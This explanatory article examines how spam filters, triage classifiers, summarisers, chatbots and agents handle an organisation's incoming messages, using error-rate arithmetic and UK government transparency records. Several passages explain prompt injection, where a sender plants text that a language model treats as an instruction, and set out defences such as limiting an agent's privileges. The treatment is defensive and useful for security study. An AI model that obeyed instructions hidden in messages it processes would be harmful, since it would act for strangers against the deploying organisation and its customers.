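# Risks and accountability of AI systems that screen, route or answer an organisation's messages

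## How AI systems handle an organisation's messages

An AI intermediary is an AI system that blocks, sorts, summarises, answers or acts on messages sent to an organisation. Spam filters are the oldest kind. A triage classifier assigns each message to a department and gives it a priority, while a summariser condenses a long email into a few lines. Chatbots answer customers directly. An agent combines a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text that generates text in response to input) with tools such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system, so it can change things outside the conversation.

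Several parties affect what such a system does. The sender writes the message. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on its own messages, and its employees read whatever the system passes on to them. The provider is the company that supplies the system or the language model inside it. Sometimes these come from different companies, and a provider that supplies only the model can be called a "model supplier".

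The systems differ mainly in what they do to a message, and this section follows one invented message through all of them. A bank customer finds a card payment of $480 on her statement that she did not make. She writes to an email address printed on an old letter from the bank: "Someone took $480 from my account on 3 March. It wasn't me. Please return the money." Suppose the law gives the bank a fixed number of days to investigate from the day it receives such a notice. Her email is then a message with legal effect, meaning that its receipt starts a deadline, a duty or a procedure. She does not mention the deadline or use the word "dispute".

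### The mail server

Her email reaches the bank by SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which mail servers use to pass on messages. The protocol dates from 1982 and does little to establish who is writing. In *RFC 5321*, a later specification of SMTP, Klensin (2008) warned that even casual users can make a message appear to come from somebody else. Kitterman (2014) explains in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* that this is possible because the mail protocols let a sending machine claim any domain (the part of an address after the @ sign).

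Engineers have since added three checks. With SPF, first specified in 2006, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against that list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail, 2007), the sending side attaches a digital signature, which the receiving server verifies with a key published by the domain's owner. A message can pass either check and still show the reader a false "From" address, because neither check covers that address. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) therefore requires a message to pass SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also ask receivers to reject mail that fails, quarantine it or take no particular action. A quarantine is a store of blocked messages that someone can inspect and release.

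According to the current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, but not that the message is safe. A fraudster who registers a domain that closely resembles a bank's can pass DMARC with it.

A failed check does not prove forgery either. Suppose the old address in the example forwards mail to the bank's present server. The connection then comes from the forwarding machine, which the customer's email service never listed, so the SPF check fails. A DKIM signature generally survives forwarding, but if her email service does not sign its messages, the complaint also fails DMARC. If the service has asked receivers to reject failures, her genuine complaint and a forged one look alike at this point. Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message based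 on that request alone; a receiver with no other information must treat the message as one to quarantine. They also concede that few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail, and they doubt that their advice will change this.

### The spam filter

Authentication checks the domain a message comes from. Deciding whether the recipient wants the message requires other methods, which have changed several times. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, recount that in the 1990s administrators wrote keyword rules by hand and volunteers ran blocklists, which were shared databases of machines known to send spam. Any mail server operator could subscribe to a blocklist, the criteria for listing were relatively open, and a listed sender could contest the decision. But some listings covered whole ranges of addresses, which cut off innocent senders along with spammers. *An Experimental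 Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* noted in 2000 that keyword rules quickly went out of date, because spammers changed their topics and vocabulary and somebody then had to update the patterns.

A filter that learns from examples avoids some of this work. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, also from 2000, credits Sahami and colleagues with the first attempt, in 1998. *Spam filter analysis* described the method in 2004. The filter counts how often each word occurs in a collection of spam and in a collection of legitimate mail. Suppose each collection holds 1,000 messages, and "account" occurs 200 times in the spam and 50 times in the legitimate mail. If the two kinds of mail are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a message that contains "account" a spam probability of 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. The method is "naive" because it treats words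 as independent of one another and multiplies their rates. If "money" has rates of 0.10 and 0.05, a message with both words scores 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.0025), or about 0.89. The filter classifies a message as spam when its score exceeds a threshold.

The customer's email contains both words. Other words might lower its score, and a modern filter also weighs the sending domain's reputation. But a complaint about theft is still at some risk of being misclassified, because it shares vocabulary with the fraudulent mail that the filter learned from.

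From the mid-2000s, large email companies trained classifiers on the mail of many customers at once, which gave them far more data than smaller operators had. Language models have recently been used as classifiers too, and *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) examines this use.

How the server handles a flagged message determines what the customer learns. If the server refuses the message during the connection, her own email service should send her a failure notice. If the message goes into quarantine, she may hear nothing, but an employee can still find it. The server can also report a successful delivery and then throw the message away, which Herr and Levine call a "silent discard". Klensin accepted that operators drop mail without notice but called the practice "extremely dangerous", and would limit it to messages that the operator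 is very confident are seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. One reason to stay silent is that a failure notice about forged mail goes to whoever owns the forged address. Another is that explaining why a message failed can help an attacker get the next one through.

### Sorting, summarising and answering

If the email passes the filter, a triage classifier assigns it to a queue. Because the customer wrote neither "dispute" nor "urgent", the classifier might send her email to general enquiries with a low priority. It would then wait for three weeks as the deadline approaches, even though a search of the bank's mail would find it at once.

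If a customer emails to say that she did not make a $480 payment on 3 March, an AI summariser could reduce her message to "Customer asks about a $480 payment on 3 March." This is not exactly false, but it omits her denial, the one statement that gives the email its legal effect. An employee who reads only the summary would think that she had asked a question, when she had in fact given notice. A summariser can also add details, such as a date or a request that the email does not contain.

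If a chatbot handles the email, an employee may never see it. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that a bank's chatbot may give inaccurate information or fail to recognise that a customer is invoking her rights under federal law. The second failure is close to the invented case. A summary by Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Warns About Risks of Chatbot Use in Consumer Finance* (2023), says that customers had complained about chatbots that recognise a dispute only from specific words or syntax, and that over 98 million consumers used a bank's chatbot in 2022. These warnings are three years old, and some of the chatbots they describe worked from menus and keyword lists. A chatbot built on a language model does not depend on such a list and may well understand "It wasn't me", but it can still tell the customer, fluently and wrongly, to wait for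 her next statement.

An agent would go on to act on the complaint. It might open the account record, file a dispute, block the card and write to the customer. Products have moved in this direction. Shrivastava reported in *Copilot can now draft emails in Outlook, manage calendar with your prompts* (April 2026) that Microsoft's assistant for Outlook had gone from summarising and drafting to prioritising mail, finding messages that need a response and creating rules for incoming mail. Microsoft says the assistant shows its progress and the user can step in at any stage. An agent at the bank could file the dispute against the wrong payment or block the wrong card. A faulty sorting rule may be worse, because it keeps misplacing similar complaints.

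A sender can also cause errors on purpose through prompt injection, which means placing text in a message so that a language model treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the sender's words together as text, with no reliable boundary between them. The effect depends on what the system can do. A manipulated summariser can mislead an employee, while an agent can itself take the action the sender wants.

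### False positives and false negatives

Filters, triage classifiers and attack detectors are all meant to flag messages of a certain class. They can flag a message that does not belong to the class (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Precision and recall measure a system's performance over many messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that belong to the class, and recall is the share of messages in the class that the system flags.

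Suppose the bank receives 1,000 emails in a day, of which 400 are spam. The filter flags 390 emails; 380 are spam and 10 are legitimate. Its precision is 380/390, or 97.4%, and its recall is 380/400, or 95%. The 20 spam messages that reach employees are false negatives, and each takes a few seconds to deal with. The customer's complaint may be among the 10 false positives.

Published figures often give either precision or recall, but not both. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* repeats a detection rate of 99.9% for Google, which means that one spam message in a thousand gets through. This figure is recall, so it does not show how much legitimate mail the filter blocks. A filter that blocked every message would have a recall of 100%. Researchers saw early that missing spam and blocking legitimate mail are not equally serious errors. Sahami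 and colleagues reported both precision and recall, and *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* introduced measures that account for how serious each kind of error is.

Which error harms the customer depends on the class that the system looks for:

| System | Class it looks for | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Spam | **Her complaint is blocked** | An employee deletes an advertisement |
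| Urgency flag | Urgent messages | An employee reads a routine email early | **Her complaint waits past the deadline** |
| Dispute detector | Payment disputes | A specialist receives an ordinary question | **Nobody starts the investigation** |
| Prompt injection detector | Attacks | **Her complaint is held back** | An attack reaches the language model |

A claim that a product has "few false positives" is reassuring for a spam filter but nearly irrelevant for an urgency flag, where the main risk is missing an urgent message. A deployer can usually move the threshold to get fewer false positives but more false negatives, or the reverse. Summaries and chatbot replies are harder to score this way, because a text can be mostly right but still get the important point wrong.

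### Who answers for the result

If the bank misses the deadline, responsibility, accountability and liability are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Calling a person or organisation responsible means attributing the outcome to what they did or failed to do. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) divides accountability into a "forum's" abilities to request information about an action, discuss that information with whoever acted, and impose a sanction. The forum may be a manager, a regulator or a court. He argues that there is no accountability without the possibility of a sanction. Liability is the legal obligation to make good a loss.

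The three can fall on different parties. The bank might be liable to the customer even if no employee is to blame. The employee who relied on the summary may have to explain herself to her manager but owe the customer nothing. The model supplier may have contributed a good deal to the error but have no duty to explain it to the customer, with whom it has no dealings. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* states that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer financial laws as the processes they replace, and that firms that deploy them may be liable when they do not.

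The customer is in a weak position because the bank chose the filter, the classifier and the chatbot, and in most of the failures above she would not find out which of them had mishandled her email. Kun notes that an audit must first establish that there is an AI system to examine, which is not always clear. A customer who receives no reply cannot tell whether her message was discarded or the bank is slow to answer, so she does not know what to ask about.

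Senders are arguably less likely than before to find out why a message was blocked. According to Gamba and colleagues, the large classifiers that replaced blocklists give senders no explanation of why a message was or was not delivered, and the main industry forum for setting delivery standards restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. They say inboxes became much cleaner while senders and users lost most of their organised means of challenging the filters, but they leave open whether inboxes could have improved without that loss.

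## What probability and computer-security theory predict

Probability theory gives a rule for setting a filter's threshold and explains why some errors are common and others go unnoticed. Computer-security theory covers senders who try to cause these errors.

### When to block a message

Let p be the probability that a message is bad, meaning spam, fraud or an attack. Let A be the cost of admitting a bad message and B the cost of blocking a good one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Admitting the message has an expected cost of pA, because it does harm only if it is bad. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pA is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

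p > B / (A + B)

This is a special case of a more general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Under this rule, which applies to any reasonable combination of costs, the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if the opposite decision is more likely to be right. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

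Suppose A is $1,000. Losing a genuine newsletter might cost $10, so the threshold for an apparent newsletter is 10/1,010, or about 0.01. Losing a genuine court order might cost $100,000, so the threshold for an apparent court order is about 0.99. No single threshold suits both. At 0.5, the filter would admit an apparent newsletter that had a 40% chance of being fraudulent and block an apparent court order that had a 40% chance of being genuine.

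The bank customer's complaint about the $480 payment contained two suspicious words, which gave it a spam probability of 0.89, or odds of 8 to 1. The filter should block a message when these odds exceed B/A, so it should block her complaint only if losing it would cost less than $8,000. A bank that counts its own fines and staff time but leaves out the customer's $480 will set B too low and block too many messages.

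B is also hard to estimate. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank knows the amount of each payment and can work out the cost of each mistake. A mail filter has to estimate the stakes from the message itself, and a fraudster can imitate a court order to get the more lenient threshold. The bank could reserve that threshold for domains it recognises, but a genuine order from an unfamiliar court would then face the stricter one.

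The rule also requires accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that naive Bayes filters usually rank messages in the right order but tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he recommends finding the working threshold by experiment. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), accuracy at one threshold is a suitable measure when the harm from each kind of error is known and fixed. When the harm varies or is uncertain, it is better to assess the probabilities themselves, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1). The harm varies for an organisation that receives both newsletters and court orders, so precision and recall at a supplier's chosen threshold are of limited use to it.

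Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) show in *Adversarial Classification* that making a filter more cautious about blocking legitimate messages can let more spam through. They tested a naive Bayes filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. When they treated a blocked legitimate message as 10 times as bad as a missed spam message, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. At 1,000 times as bad, it missed 165 and blocked one.

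### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacks (its recall) and 1% of legitimate messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate messages. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged messages are attacks, a precision of about 9%.

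If 40% of the mail were bad, as with the spam in the bank example, the same detector would have a precision of over 98%. A supplier's precision figure therefore does not apply to an organisation with a different mix of mail. When attacks are rare, better recall hardly improves precision, and even perfect recall would raise it only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting false positives from 1% to 0.1% of legitimate mail would raise precision to about 50%.

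*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be genuine. With 100 false alarms a day, the figure would be about 2%, and he expected staff to stop paying attention. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and similar plants. The arithmetic is sound whatever the frequencies, but the claim about staff is less certain.

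Acting on every alarm also has a cost. With A at $1,000, blocking everything that the email detector flags stops 99 attacks and saves $99,000, but it also blocks 999 legitimate messages. If losing a legitimate message costs more than about $99 on average, blocking costs more than it saves. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which reacting to every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" to resolve this. Waiting is less attractive when a message starts a legal deadline.

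### Errors that nobody counts

Employees see the spam that a filter lets through and can report it, but they rarely see the legitimate mail that it blocks. The bank's filter flagged 390 messages in a day, 10 of them legitimate. If one sender calls to complain and nobody discovers the other nine errors, the bank will record a precision of 99.7% instead of the true 97.4%.

*The War Against Spam*, by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that many Gmail users almost never search the spam folder for legitimate mail. It also cites how rarely users feel the need to check the folder as evidence of the filter's high precision. That does not follow, because users may also leave the folder alone because they do not know that anything is missing.

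A filter that learns from user reports can also keep repeating its mistakes, because it may get no feedback on the messages it blocks. Theorists call this kind of learning "apple tasting", after a sorter who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and so learns nothing about the ones he throws away. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives spam filtering as an example.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a filter that receives labels only for the mail it accepts may never recover from early errors. Roughly translated to email, the proof supposes that a tenth of the mail, such as notices from a particular agency, has no features in common with the rest. The notices are legitimate but should only just clear the threshold for delivery. The filter starts from a limited sample of labelled mail, and chance errors in that sample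 may lead it to place the notices below the threshold. It then blocks them all and receives no further labels for them, and nothing it learns from other mail changes its estimate. The total loss grows in proportion to the number of messages. Real notices share some vocabulary with other mail, which gives a filter indirect evidence, so the theorem shows that this failure can happen but does not establish how often it does.

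One early remedy admits a random share of the messages that the filter would otherwise block, and reduces the share over time. Jiang and colleagues instead admit a case when the model is too uncertain to reject it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that some tasks remain learnable under this one-sided feedback without randomness. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) found that the random method may collect more labels than it needs, and that some standard learning methods did better without modification.

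But somebody still has to look at suspicious mail and label it. A deployer can do this without delivering the mail, by inspecting a random sample of the quarantine. A random tenth of the bank's 390 flagged messages would contain, on average, one of the ten legitimate ones. Helping users find the errors can also help spammers. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting the spam folder by score, but the order would have been very useful to spammers who regularly test whether their messages arrive.

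### One filter for many organisations

Large email companies filter mail for many organisations, and products from different suppliers may use the same language model. Researchers call this kind of concentration "algorithmic monoculture" and worry that the same errors will affect the same people everywhere. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) attributes it partly to cost, because few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

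Suppose a law firm sends a notice to three banks, and each bank's filter has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking it. If the errors are independent, all three banks block the notice one time in a million. If the banks share a filter that treats the three copies alike, all three block it one time in a hundred. The average number of blocked copies is the same in both cases, but the shared filter concentrates the losses on a few senders. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) concludes that when errors are correlated, advice to "try another place" gives far less protection than people expect.

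This calculation exaggerates the difference, since separate filters are trained on similar spam and their errors are not independent. A shared filter may also be more accurate because it is trained on more mail. If three separate filters each had a 2% error rate, the shared one would halve the number of blocked notices, though it would still make total failure much more likely.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can reduce the overall quality of decisions even when it is more accurate for each organisation alone. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) finds that monoculture can leave decision-makers with applicants they like less, while more applicants get their first choice. Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026),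 he and Hedden doubt that it raises the risk of "systemic exclusion".

Much of this work concerns employers or lenders who choose among applicants, and it applies only partly to email. Banks do not compete for a customer's complaint, and she cannot take it to a different bank. A shared filter matters to her mainly if she tries a second address at her own bank and the same filter blocks that message too. Senders who write to many organisations are more exposed. The organisations are too, because a spammer who gets past the shared filter can reach all of them.

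### The game between sender and filter

Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game. The filter first learns from undisguised mail. The spammer then looks for the changes that bring a message's score below the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if getting through is worth that effort. In response, the filter checks whether each innocent-looking message could be disguised spam, and adjusts its estimate of how likely the message is to be spam.

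In one version of the experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The ordinary filter had missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the words were added, and it missed all 481 afterwards. A filter designed to counter the trick missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the redesigned one missed 164. In the added-words test, the redesigned filter also reduced false positives from two to none, even though it was stricter, because when a spammer disguises nearly every message, an undisguised one is more likely to be genuine.

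These results make the prepared filter look better than it would in practice, because they assume that both players know each other's costs and that the filter knows exactly which kind of trick to expect. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, but it also gives efficient methods for learning enough about a simple class of filters to attack them.

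Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the added-words version never settled. The spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate mail. Those words then become common in spam, so the filter stops counting them as evidence of legitimate mail and the spammer drops them. Once they are rare in spam again, they become useful again and the spammer returns to them. Taylor and colleagues saw something similar at Google, where the source and content of a determined campaign could change hourly. A filter's measured error rate can therefore go out of date because spammers respond to an effective filter by changing their messages.

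Only the spammer adapts in this model, while legitimate senders keep writing as before. This is realistic because the bank customer does not know that "account" and "money" count against her, and she has no reason to reword a complaint that she believes has arrived.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A spammer wants his message to reach a reader, but a sender who writes to an AI agent may want the agent to use its access to the organisation's systems on his behalf. Computer scientists knew of a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user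 named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. He had no authority to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

In Hardy's example, the code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became dangerous only when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write to the folder. Hardy attributed the fault to the combination of two sources of authority, the user's and the compiler's own. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. An AI agent that handles email is in a similar position because it works on a stranger's text with the deployer's permissions.

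In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre applied the idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. It starts with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. The attacker types text into a web form, and the database runs part of it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the text as an instruction.

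David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it processes everything as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the likely next token. Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to prioritise the deployer's instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but they impose a distinction that the model does not inherently make. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, since an attacker can always reword them. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

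His argument explains why there is no guarantee against prompt injection. It applies to current language models, not to every possible design, and only experiments can measure how often attacks succeed. Even a low attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants) gives little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each message had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 100 messages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

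### Limiting the damage

Even if a model can be fooled, its deployer can restrict what it is able to do. Hardy proposed a restriction of this kind, giving the compiler a "capability" for each file that both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. The user would have to supply the capability for the debugging file. Since he had none for the billing file, he could not have directed the compiler to it.

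David C likewise puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model than on keeping malicious text away from it. He favours a principle, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no access to privileged tools. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

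Limiting what an agent can do for each sender is a strong defence because it does not depend on detecting the attack. A bank could let its agent open a dispute for any customer who writes in, but not change an address or send money. However, the agent must apply the right person's privileges, and email authentication checks only the domain, so it cannot confirm that the sender is the account holder. If the agent treats every sender as a stranger, it cannot look up the disputed payment, and an employee has to do more of the work.

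Restricting tools also does less to protect systems that only summarise messages. Even if the system has no access to payments, a manipulated summary can describe a fraudulent request as routine, and an employee may then approve it with her own authority.

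## Error rates in published records and audits of working systems

UK government departments publish transparency records, which describe in a standard format the algorithmic tools they use. Three of these records, all from late 2025, cover tools that sort incoming messages. These tools affect how soon an employee reads a message and what label it carries, but none of them decides a benefit claim or sends a reply.

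### The urgency flag for benefit claimants

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Claimants write to their case managers through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025) describes a classifier that checks about 2 million messages a month for signs that a claimant is at risk of harm. It highlights flagged messages in red on the case manager's dashboard.

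The classifier is simple by current standards. It searches each message for particular words and phrases, weights them, and estimates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, it adds the flag. The department considered large language models but does not currently use them for this. Previously, specialist staff added flags by hand, which took over 24 hours.

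DWP reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024. For every 1,000 urgent messages, the tool finds 797 and misses 203. Those 797 are 15.3% of everything it flags, so it flags about 5,200 messages, about 4,400 of them wrongly. The department says low precision is expected when the outcome is rare, which agrees with the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section.

Because 85% of the flags are wrong, a case manager opens five or six routine messages early for each urgent one. Under the rule that sets thresholds by weighing the harm from each type of error, this is reasonable if reading a routine message early does far less harm than leaving an urgent one to wait, and if case managers still take the flags seriously.

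The department does not publish the share of messages that are urgent, so these figures do not show how many people the errors affect. If 1% were urgent, the tool would miss about 4,000 urgent messages a month and wrongly flag about 88,000 routine ones. If 0.1% were urgent, it would miss about 400 and wrongly flag about 8,800. About 1% of the messages in the data used to build the tool were urgent (53,635, against 5,354,268 non-urgent ones), but the non-urgent messages were a random sample, so the real share is probably lower.

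The recall figure may also be too high. The specialist staff whose flags served as training labels examined only messages that contained certain keywords. DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without those keywords may therefore appear in the data as non-urgent. If a parent wrote, "The kids had nothing this morning either," and used none of the keywords, the message would train the classifier to treat such wording as routine.

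Suppose 1,000 urgent messages contain a keyword and another 250 do not. The tool finds 797 of the 1,000 and 50 of the 250. A check against keyword-based labels would give a recall of 79.7%, but the true figure would be 847 out of 1,250, or 67.8%. The same check would count the 50 as false alarms, so it would slightly understate precision. The department does not explain how it decided which messages were urgent in 2024, so the size of any such error is unknown.

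According to PublicTechnology's report on the tool, case managers read all 2 million messages, flagged or not. They can also add a flag themselves. The harm from a false negative is therefore a delay, but the department does not publish how long unflagged messages wait.

### The Foreign Office's correspondence

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) uses a more elaborate system on one public mailbox. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* (2025) reports that the mailbox has received an average of 30,540 emails a month since the system went live in March 2024. An outside supplier, CEOX Services, built the system on Microsoft software, and several of its parts now use versions of the language model GPT-4.1.

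The system first decides whether an email should go to another department, receive a standard reply or become a case. It also summarises the email, identifies its theme and copies details such as the sender's name into a case management system. Employees still prepare and release the replies.

The record gives the original classifier's accuracy on the first of these decisions as 0.73. According to a later entry, its replacement scored about 0.6 and the "old model" had turned out to score about 0.34. If these figures apply to the whole mailbox, the original classifier would have put about 8,100 emails a month in the wrong category at 0.73 accuracy, or about 20,200 at 0.34. The replacement would still get about 12,200 wrong.

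The FCDO does not explain the difference between 0.73 and 0.34. It gives no date or sample size for either test and does not say whether the categories stayed the same. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the original classifier had 454 training records and even a test on a fifth as many would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

One possible cause is that the department shortened the training emails to the portion that indicated the category. If it also tested the classifier on shortened emails, the test was easier than the real task, in which the relevant sentence may come after three paragraphs of background. The mail may also have changed after March 2024. A deployer that relied on the first figure would have expected fewer than half the errors that the second implies.

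Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Sending a visa question to the wrong team may delay the reply by a few days, but if the sender's details are wrong, she may never get it. The department identifies incorrect names and email addresses as the system's key risk. Its original model for extracting the sender's name and address had a recall of 0.66, so it missed about a third of the details it should have found. A newer model does similar work, but the record has no detailed performance figures for it.

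Another part of the system labels emails "No Response Required" if they contain offensive language or ask no policy question. It gives its reasoning and cites the text it relied on. Its accuracy was 0.9 in user acceptance testing, which a customer carries out before putting software into use. That figure is hard to interpret without precision or recall. If 10 emails in 100 needed no response, a tool that never applied the label would be right 90% of the time, and so would a tool that applied it to those 10 emails and to 10 others that deserved an answer. The first tool would deprive nobody of an answer, but at the mailbox's volume the second would mislabel the emails of about 3,000 people a month.

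Microsoft's content filter is another source of error. If the filter flags an email as too offensive or sensitive, the language model returns nothing useful, and the FCDO classifies the email as offensive so that an employee can review it. An email about a relative being tortured in a foreign prison could therefore receive the same label as a string of insults. The FCDO chose how to handle these emails, but Microsoft decides which ones trigger the filter. The record does not give the number of emails affected.

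As a safeguard, the department's employees review all emails after triage and can change the labels. A wrong label is therefore less serious than a silent discard, provided that the reviewers notice the error. Before triage, the emails pass through the department's ordinary spam filter and firewall, for which the record contains no error rate.

### The Whitemail scanner

DWP also receives "whitemail", its name for post that is not one of its own forms and that its automatic rules cannot handle. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), an AI system reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day. One part looks for people who may need urgent help, under eight headings such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug and alcohol misuse. Staff receive a daily list of the letters it flags and decide whether to act. A second part sorts the rest into nine themes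 such as "change of address".

Both parts use BART, a language model from Facebook, in a version that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The system turns each heading into a statement, such as "This letter is about domestic abuse", and the model estimates whether the letter supports it. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the category, so a system can go into service without anyone collecting a large set of real letters with known answers.

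The department tested the system on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It reports that the system handled the test data "without failure". A test this small cannot rule out a high error rate, because a system that missed one letter in ten would still get all 15 right about one time in five. The department also used these documents to adjust the wording of the labels and the confidence thresholds, so the test was not independent.

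Synthetic letters may also be easier for the scanner than real ones. Someone who writes a test letter about domestic abuse is likely to make abuse its subject. A real claimant might write mainly to report a new address and mention in passing that she left because her partner had hit her. If the scanner missed that sentence, her letter could go on to the second part and be labelled "change of address".

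After the launch, staff reviewed the system's output every day, and DWP reports that precision improved as they adjusted the thresholds. It publishes no figures for precision, recall or any other measure. The output did not include the letters that the scanner missed, so the review could not measure recall, which may have fallen as precision rose. DWP nevertheless says that no key risk was identified at any stage.

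The scanner adds to the existing casework, which continues as before, so there is a reasonable argument that it can only help. A person whose letter it misses should be no worse off than she was without it, as long as staff do not come to treat a letter's absence from the list as a sign that the letter can wait.

Claimants who do not know that a system scans their letters cannot report that it overlooked them. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, January 2025) described an internal data protection assessment which held that people whose letters are scanned "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, objected to the processing of medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent.

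### What departments can measure about themselves

The unflattering figures in these records are the most believable, because a department has little reason to invent a precision of 15.3% or an accuracy of 0.34. The descriptions of how the tools work are also useful. An outsider can find the weakness in the recall figure only because DWP disclosed where its labels came from.

But each department chose its own measure and test data, and none of the three records includes an independent check of the results, so the figures cannot be used to rank the tools. The recall of 79.7% for urgent messages and the accuracy of 0.6 for email categories describe different tasks, and the Whitemail scanner has no published error rate.

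The records also describe tools that lasted long enough to be worth recording. Toth reported that DWP had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including some meant to improve communication. A government spokesperson replied that such projects are deliberately short and that not all of them are expected to become permanent. If departments drop the tools that perform worst, the published records will overstate how reliable a typical attempt at AI triage is.

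DWP could obtain better figures fairly easily. To estimate true recall, somebody has to read a random sample of unflagged messages and count the urgent ones. If 1% of journal messages were urgent, about one unflagged message in 470 would be, and a reader would need to read more than 9,000 to find 20. That would be a large task for an outside auditor, but case managers already read every message, so the department could ask some of them to record, before seeing the flag, whether each one was urgent.

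Public field measurements from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find for spam filters on business mail and for customer-service chatbots, both of which the bank customer might encounter. For chatbots, the figures that operators can easily collect are poor substitutes. A company can count the conversations that end without a transfer to an employee, but that count does not separate satisfied customers from those who received a wrong answer and gave up.

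### An outside audit of three spam filters

An outsider can measure some of a filter's errors without the operator's help by arranging to receive mail of a known kind. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), computer scientists at North Carolina State University, did this during the 2020 US election to find out whether the filters treated the two main parties alike. The filters have changed since, so the results don't describe current products, but the method is still instructive.

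The researchers opened 102 email accounts, 34 each with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to the mailing lists of two presidential candidates, 78 candidates for the Senate and 156 for the House of Representatives. The accounts received 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020. The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched, so that no owner's habits could influence the filter.

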